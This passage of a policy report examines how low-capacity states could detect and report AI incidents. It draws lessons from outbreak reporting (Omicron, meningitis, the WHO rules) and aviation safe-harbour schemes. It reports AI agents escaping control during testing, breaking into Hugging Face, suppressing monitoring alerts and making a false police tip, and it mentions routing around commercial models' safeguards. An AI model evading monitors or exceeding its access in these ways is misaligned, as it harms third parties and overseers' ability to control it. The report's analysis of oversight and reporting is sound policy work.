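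The Hugging Face case also weakens the claim that outsiders are irrelevant to loss of control. Once agents leave the laboratory, their first victim could be anywhere. A hospital in Lusaka might hold the earliest evidence, but it would be less likely than Hugging Face to recognise an intrusion quickly. Ordinary cybersecurity in low-capacity states therefore has some value for early warning about frontier AI, though it is very different from the AI monitoring that most capacity-building plans propose.

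Local people seem to be essential for noticing a harm when it is private, slow or involves a language that the developer reads badly. That describes the fever-syrup overdose and much of what Orembo worries about, such as unfair welfare decisions. But some misuse can be detected without them. Grok's images were visible from anywhere, and Anthropic caught the 2025 hacking campaign from its own records.

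*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay one of METR's investigators wrote in a personal capacity, calls the break-in a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Nobody can test that judgement yet. But the July agents were clumsy enough to crash a shared service and set off several alarms, and OpenAI still took weeks to work out what was happening. More capable agents might leave less evidence.

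### What a low-capacity state could do once warned

A state that cannot detect these events can still prepare to receive warnings about them. Australia lost a day and a half because a developer's email landed in an inbox that staff checked once a day. A small country could publish one address for AI and security warnings, give it to the main developers, and pay two or three people to take turns watching it, including on weekends. Many countries already have a national computer emergency team that could do this. The person on duty also needs the phone number of whoever runs each important government system, or the warning will be delayed as it was in Canberra.

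After a break-in, the first steps are ordinary security work. Staff can take the affected system offline, replace its passwords and copy its logs before anyone repairs it. They should ask the developer exactly when the intrusion happened and which parts of the system the agent reached, and ask it to promise to preserve its own records. Services Australia had specialists to confirm the weakness. A ministry without specialists could leave a statistics portal switched off until a neighbour or the developer had helped to check it, but it could not keep a hospital's patient records offline for long.

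Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The data also stayed inside the company, which might matter even more to a government. Few poor ministries own hardware that can run such a model, so it would be good for a regional body to take on this work before an emergency.

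Indonesia's example is easier to copy when a publicly available service is harmful. A government with power over internet providers can block a chatbot or one of its functions while it waits for a fix. That power also makes it easy to silence critics, so a block should have an end date and a published reason.

Misuse in a small language needs to be reported more discreetly. If a lecturer in Maiduguri finds that a model explains bomb-making in Kanuri, a public warning would tell its readers how to get the instructions. The lecturer could privately send the conversation and a translation to the developer and to one of the AI institutes, which could check whether other companies' models do the same. The developer could then fix the problem in every country where it runs the model.

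None of this would detect a copy of a model on a laptop near Lake Chad. The police would need informants, captured devices and someone who can read the questions the group typed.

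## Whether those who know will report

Better monitoring helps other countries only if those who learn of an incident report it. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that they will. Experience with disease surveillance supports that doubt, because governments that report outbreaks honestly have often suffered for it.

### Omicron and the price of an honest report

On 24 November 2021 South Africa told WHO about Omicron, a new variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. *Genetic diversity and spread dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 variants present in African populations* dates the earliest known South African sample to 8 November, about 16 days before that report, and the first from Botswana to 11 November. Scientists in the region also shared the variant's genetic sequence with researchers abroad.

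Britain was the first country to ban flights from southern Africa, and many others followed, according to an article titled *Omicron*. The United States restricted entry on 26 November, but *Critical national response in coping with Omicron variant* reports that the first American known to have Omicron had returned from South Africa on 22 November. Omicron was already the dominant variant in Britain by the time it lifted its ban on 15 December. The bans badly hurt southern Africa's tourism. *The End of the Beginning* adds that patients in the region were often the last to get vaccines updated for Omicron, which drug companies had developed with the help of the shared data.

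Critics warned that the travel bans would discourage other countries from reporting. South Africa's own scientists kept reporting, and announced two more Omicron lineages in April 2022. But South Africa has university laboratories that publish quickly. A government that controls its country's only laboratory could suppress a result more easily.

Such bans are common even when WHO advises against them. *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (Worsnop 2016) found that 47 of WHO's 193 members imposed trade or travel barriers during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Mexico, where the outbreak began, lost $2.3 billion in trade that spring. Democracies with weak health systems were the most likely to impose barriers. Worsnop argues that their governments wanted political cover because voters would blame them if the disease arrived and hospitals couldn't cope. Low capacity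 in one country can therefore make another less willing to report. Barriers can also keep out the people and supplies needed to fight an outbreak (Worsnop 2017, *Provoking Barriers*).

### When silence stops paying

Ge (2025), in *Empowered by Information*, models a government's choice between reporting a severe outbreak and hiding it. Count the damage from an outbreak without foreign help as 1. Help from abroad reduces the damage by *m*, and bans cost the country *b*, so a government that reports loses

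(1 − *m*) + *b*

If it successfully hides the outbreak, it gets no help and faces no bans, so it loses 1. In the model, rich countries send more help and impose fewer bans when they have close ties with the affected country, because its losses hurt them too. Once they are sure that the outbreak is severe, they choose

*m* = (1 + α) / γ and *b* = (1 − α) / λ

where α measures the closeness of those ties from 0 to 1, and γ and λ reflect what help and bans cost the rich countries. The table uses invented values, with γ = 2 and λ = 1.

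| | Close ties (α = 0.8) | Weak ties (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Help received | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Cost of bans | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Loss if the government reports | 0.3 | 1.35 |
| Loss if it hides the outbreak and WHO says nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Loss if it hides the outbreak and WHO publishes | Slightly over 0.3 | Slightly over 1.35 |

A government with close ties reports regardless, but one with weak ties reports only if it expects WHO to publish, because silence would then gain it nothing and damage its reputation. WHO lacked this power during SARS. It received an early hint of an outbreak in southern China on 27 November 2002, but the Chinese government dismissed its request for information. WHO issued its first global alert 15 weeks after the hint.

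Ge finds that after the 2005 Regulations gave WHO the power to publish without a government's consent, reporting rose among countries with weak ties to the United States and its allies, but not among those with weak ties to China or Russia. Ge measured reporting by the number of outbreak notices on WHO's website. WHO writes these notices, so part of the rise may reflect WHO's use of its new power rather than greater openness by governments. Omicron also fits the model badly, since South Africa had close links with Britain and still faced a ban.

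The threat of publication works only if someone outside the government can find out about an incident. For AI, that might be a journalist, a foreign institute or the developer.

States would probably be more willing to report failures of foreign AI than disease outbreaks at home, because other countries would have less reason to penalize them. If Ghana reported that an American chatbot had recommended a dangerous dose, other countries might block the chatbot, but they would have no reason to ban flights from Ghana. The United States would be closer to South Africa's position, because the report could hurt one of its own companies. The outbreak studies may therefore overstate the reluctance of countries that only use foreign AI. They are a better guide to the behavior of host states and of ministries whose own software has failed.

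### What the officials who notify WHO report

In late 2019, Packer, Halabi and colleagues surveyed the offices that notify WHO of outbreaks (*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 2021). Offices in 121 of 196 countries responded, and more than 35% said that officials in other ministries had to clear their notifications.

| Factor | Share of offices that named it |
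|---|---|
| Concern about how WHO will use the information | 53% |
| Uncertainty about how to report | 53% |
| Concern about confidentiality | 45% |
| Lack of authority to notify | 41% |
| Political challenges | 41% |
| Possible damage to the country's image | 40% |
| Too little money | 34% |
| Possible damage to tourism or trade | 33% |
| Too few staff | 31% |
| Weak surveillance or detection | 31% |

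Political worries rank somewhat above shortages. But these officials work in the capital and deal with outbreaks that somebody has already noticed, so they can't easily judge how many go unnoticed. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, field epidemiologists, who work closer to patients, described substantial shortages of staff, tests and time as well as political and bureaucratic barriers. A survey of AI officials in capital cities would probably have the same bias.

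Only 5% of the offices told Packer and colleagues that they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a possible emergency, and one of those gave "maybe fear of its impact" as the reason. *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* likewise found no evidence of intentional non-compliance. These findings are only mildly reassuring, because few officials would admit in a survey for WHO that they had broken its rules.

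### How aviation protects people who report

Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the FAA, which could fine them or take away their licences, so NASA runs the confidential US reporting scheme, ASRS. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

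EU law similarly protects aviation staff who report honest mistakes, but not those who cause harm deliberately or show severe disregard for an obvious risk. Protection from an employer or regulator does not necessarily prevent prosecution, and after a fatal crash the public may press hard for charges.

Denmark provides the best-known evidence that such protection increases reporting. In 2001 it passed a law that protected aviation staff from punishment for mistakes they reported and kept their reports confidential. Its air traffic control company received about 15 reports in the year before the scheme began and more than 900 in the first year after. But the law also made reporting compulsory and let the authorities fine people who failed to report, so the increase shows what protection and a duty to report can achieve together.

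*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends this approach, known as a "just culture", for AI. It warns that when nobody is clearly responsible for an AI system, people may argue over blame instead of learning how an accident happened. Chatzipanagiotis, as summarised by Ansari in *Beyond Training* (2026), applies aviation's lessons to the EU AI Act, arguing that incident reporting should be separate from legal liability and that independent investigators should examine the incidents.

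Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, companies report incidents to a regulator that can also take action against them, so their lawyers have good reason to write the reports cautiously. Companies might tell more to an investigator with no power to fine them, and the regulator could still build its own case from other evidence. A small state could hardly afford two AI agencies, but a regional investigator could work alongside its existing regulators.

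The comparison with pilots suits an engineer at OpenAI better than OpenAI itself. An engineer who reports an escaped agent may lose their job and has little control over how the company runs its tests. The company chose the tests, profits from the models and can pay for lawyers. Aviation's experience is therefore a stronger argument for protecting employees than for leniency toward their employers.

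### What disclosure brought AI companies in 2026

OpenAI told the public and the EU about the Hugging Face break-in, and the EU's AI Office opened an investigation in response. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company's legal risks had grown after it alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its models. Fifteen US states demanded more transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.

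California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The evidence includes OpenAI's own publications, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that the company should have published less. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the state cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and the company's research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

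But California also accuses OpenAI of telling the public too little. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports, notified affected organisations and worked constructively with the state. It said the state had singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

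The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and to change how it works, and either could cost far more.

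OpenAI might have been sued even if it had kept quiet. On 12 November four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together, although the five companies had disclosed very different amounts about their agents. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on reported incidents at several of the companies, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

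Fischer and Presta note that companies are mostly not legally responsible when their AI agents break into other systems, because the main US hacking law requires intent. A company may therefore have less to fear from a break-in than from a misleading statement about it. That gives companies a reason to be accurate, but also to say as little as possible.

It is too early to tell whether the lawsuits have made companies more secretive. After California announced its investigation of OpenAI in September, Anthropic still told the State Department and the Philadelphia police in October about its own models' behaviour. But Anthropic is only one company, and it made both disclosures before California sued.

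### Fines for silence and leniency for candour

A developer that finds a fault in its own model can often repair it without telling anyone, so reporting earns it much less than it would earn a health ministry that needs the developer's help. A fine for silence can make up the difference. Call the fine *F* and the chance that somebody discovers a hidden incident *s*. The reporter's choice from earlier then becomes

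*pB* + *sF* > *W* + *qL*

Suppose that the benefit of reporting just covers the work, so *pB* and *W* cancel out, and that a report has a 30% chance of leading to lawsuits and lost business costing $20 million, an expected loss of $6 million. These numbers are invented, except for the $1 million fine, which is California's maximum for one violation of SB 53.

| Rule | Chance of discovery needed to make reporting worthwhile |
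|---|---|
| $1 million fine for silence | No chance is high enough |
| $60 million fine for silence | Over 10% |
| $60 million fine, with leniency that halves the loss from reporting | Over 5% |
| No fine and no leniency | No chance is high enough |

The first row shows why a small fine may achieve little by itself. The second suggests that a large fine can work even if most hidden incidents stay hidden. But in a country where nobody monitors AI, *s* is close to zero, so even a huge fine would not persuade a company to report. Better monitoring makes companies more willing to report first, because it raises the chance of discovery.

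The EU relies on fines, which for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine them for failing to manage the risks that a report reveals. India's penalty-free approach, which is closer to the norm in Schwab and colleagues' sample, should make voluntary reporting less frightening but gives a reluctant company no reason to start. Neither approach has much of a record, because India's database is still only planned and the EU could not fine these developers until August 2026.

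Safe harbours, which GovAI wants governments to pilot, would reduce *L*, the loss from reporting. The FAA already runs a similar programme for airlines. If an airline discloses an accidental violation before the FAA discovers it, and then fixes the problem, the FAA can waive the fine.

The same programme shows how leniency can go wrong. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure but let Southwest keep flying them for several days without the checks. The FAA later proposed a $10.2 million fine, after its own inspectors complained. A company that reports an escaped AI agent should therefore get leniency only if it also stops the test and preserves the records.

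A safe harbour also binds only the government that grants it. A promise from the AI Office would not have stopped California or the four non-profit groups from suing. Parliament or Congress could offer wider protection, but taking away victims' right to compensation would be hard to defend. It seems fairer to waive fines for prompt, honest reports and keep that right intact.

### What a low-capacity state gets for reporting

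*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) uses meningitis reports from 54 African countries to provide unusually good evidence that rewards affect reporting. After an outbreak at the 1987 Hajj, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to get a vaccine that cost $55, more than many could afford. Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on pilgrims from countries where meningitis was common, so a government that reported cases could make the journey harder for its citizens.

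The incentive changed in 1996, when WHO helped set up an international supply of subsidised vaccine. To get it, a country had to show that cases in the affected districts had passed an epidemic threshold.

Under the Hajj rules, the number of countries reporting any meningitis fell by an extra 5% of the sample each year, or nearly three countries. After the vaccine programme began, it rose by about 6% a year. Measles reporting did not change in a similar way, so a general decline and recovery in monitoring is unlikely to explain the pattern. The fall was also much larger outside the "meningitis belt", the countries most prone to outbreaks. Countries outside the belt could credibly claim to have no cases.

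Part of the change may still reflect the disease itself, because large outbreaks struck in 1987 and 1996. Along with the vaccines, WHO introduced a standard way to report meningitis. Laxminarayan and colleagues doubt that this standard explains the rise, since they would expect it to help most inside the belt, but they caution that their study cannot prove causation.

Governments have also withheld information to bargain for rewards. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with WHO's laboratory network because it wanted fairer access to the vaccines companies made from them. *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests* notes that some Western countries feared giving in to "viral blackmail", but that Indonesia had an understandable interest in protecting its own people.

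The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, tries to settle this dispute in advance. Countries would share samples and genetic data. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as they made them, at least half as a donation. Governments left the details to a separate annex, which they were still negotiating after they adopted the agreement. The bargain rewards the sharing of biological material and distributes the products according to need, so the first country to report would not necessarily receive more. It does at least address the complaint that southern Africa supplied data and then waited for vaccines.

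Nothing similar exists for AI. A low-capacity state that reports an incident today might get a thank-you, or no answer. Schwab and colleagues point out that states without frontier developers must govern models built by companies that they "cannot license or tax". Because these states depend on those companies, they might hesitate to embarrass them by reporting an incident.

There seems to be no documented case of an AI company cutting off a country because it reported an incident. Indonesia went much further than reporting when it blocked Grok, and X responded by promising more safeguards. But Indonesia has about 280 million people, and the government of a country with a much smaller market might reasonably worry more about being cut off. It could report through a regional body.

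The most useful reward would probably be a quick repair. A developer could promise to investigate any well-documented report within two weeks, correct the fault in the language concerned and tell the ministry what it found. It could also help pay for the clinic's extra work. Like the meningitis programme, the developer would need to ask for evidence, or ministries might exaggerate minor faults to get free help. In the fever-syrup example, reporting was worthwhile for the ministry because it raised the chance of a repair.

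### Telling unwillingness from inability

A failure to detect an incident is easiest to distinguish from a failure to report it when there is a record of when the reporter knew. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after documenting it. The company says it wanted to finish its own investigation first. That isn't necessarily concealment, but better detection would not have shortened those 29 days.

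Researchers can also distinguish unwillingness to report from inability when incentives change but the ability to detect incidents stays roughly the same, as it may have in the meningitis study. *Concealing Disease*, a later study by Worsnop, looked at outbreak reports from 1996 to 2014 and found evidence that both unwillingness and inability had caused delays. It concludes that building surveillance is critical but may not be enough.

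Comparing countries is less informative. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* found that delays were associated with both civil liberties and human development. Rich countries often have both freer newspapers and better laboratories, so it is hard to tell which one shortened the delay.

A government may lack monitoring capacity because it chose not to build it. Laxminarayan and Malani (2006), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, model governments that decide both how much to spend on looking for disease and whether to report it. A government that expects only trouble from what it finds has a reason to look less. An outsider would see a shortage of staff and might offer training, even though the government never wanted the staff.

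Malawi's experience with drug reports supports a more hopeful view. Reports rose sharply after a programme trained health workers, without any obvious new reward for the government. Training might well also produce reports of wrong doses given by a foreign chatbot, since these would mostly embarrass its developer, just as side effects usually embarrass a drug's maker. Training is less likely to produce reports about a ministry's own welfare software, because the officials who would have to approve them may be the ones who bought it.
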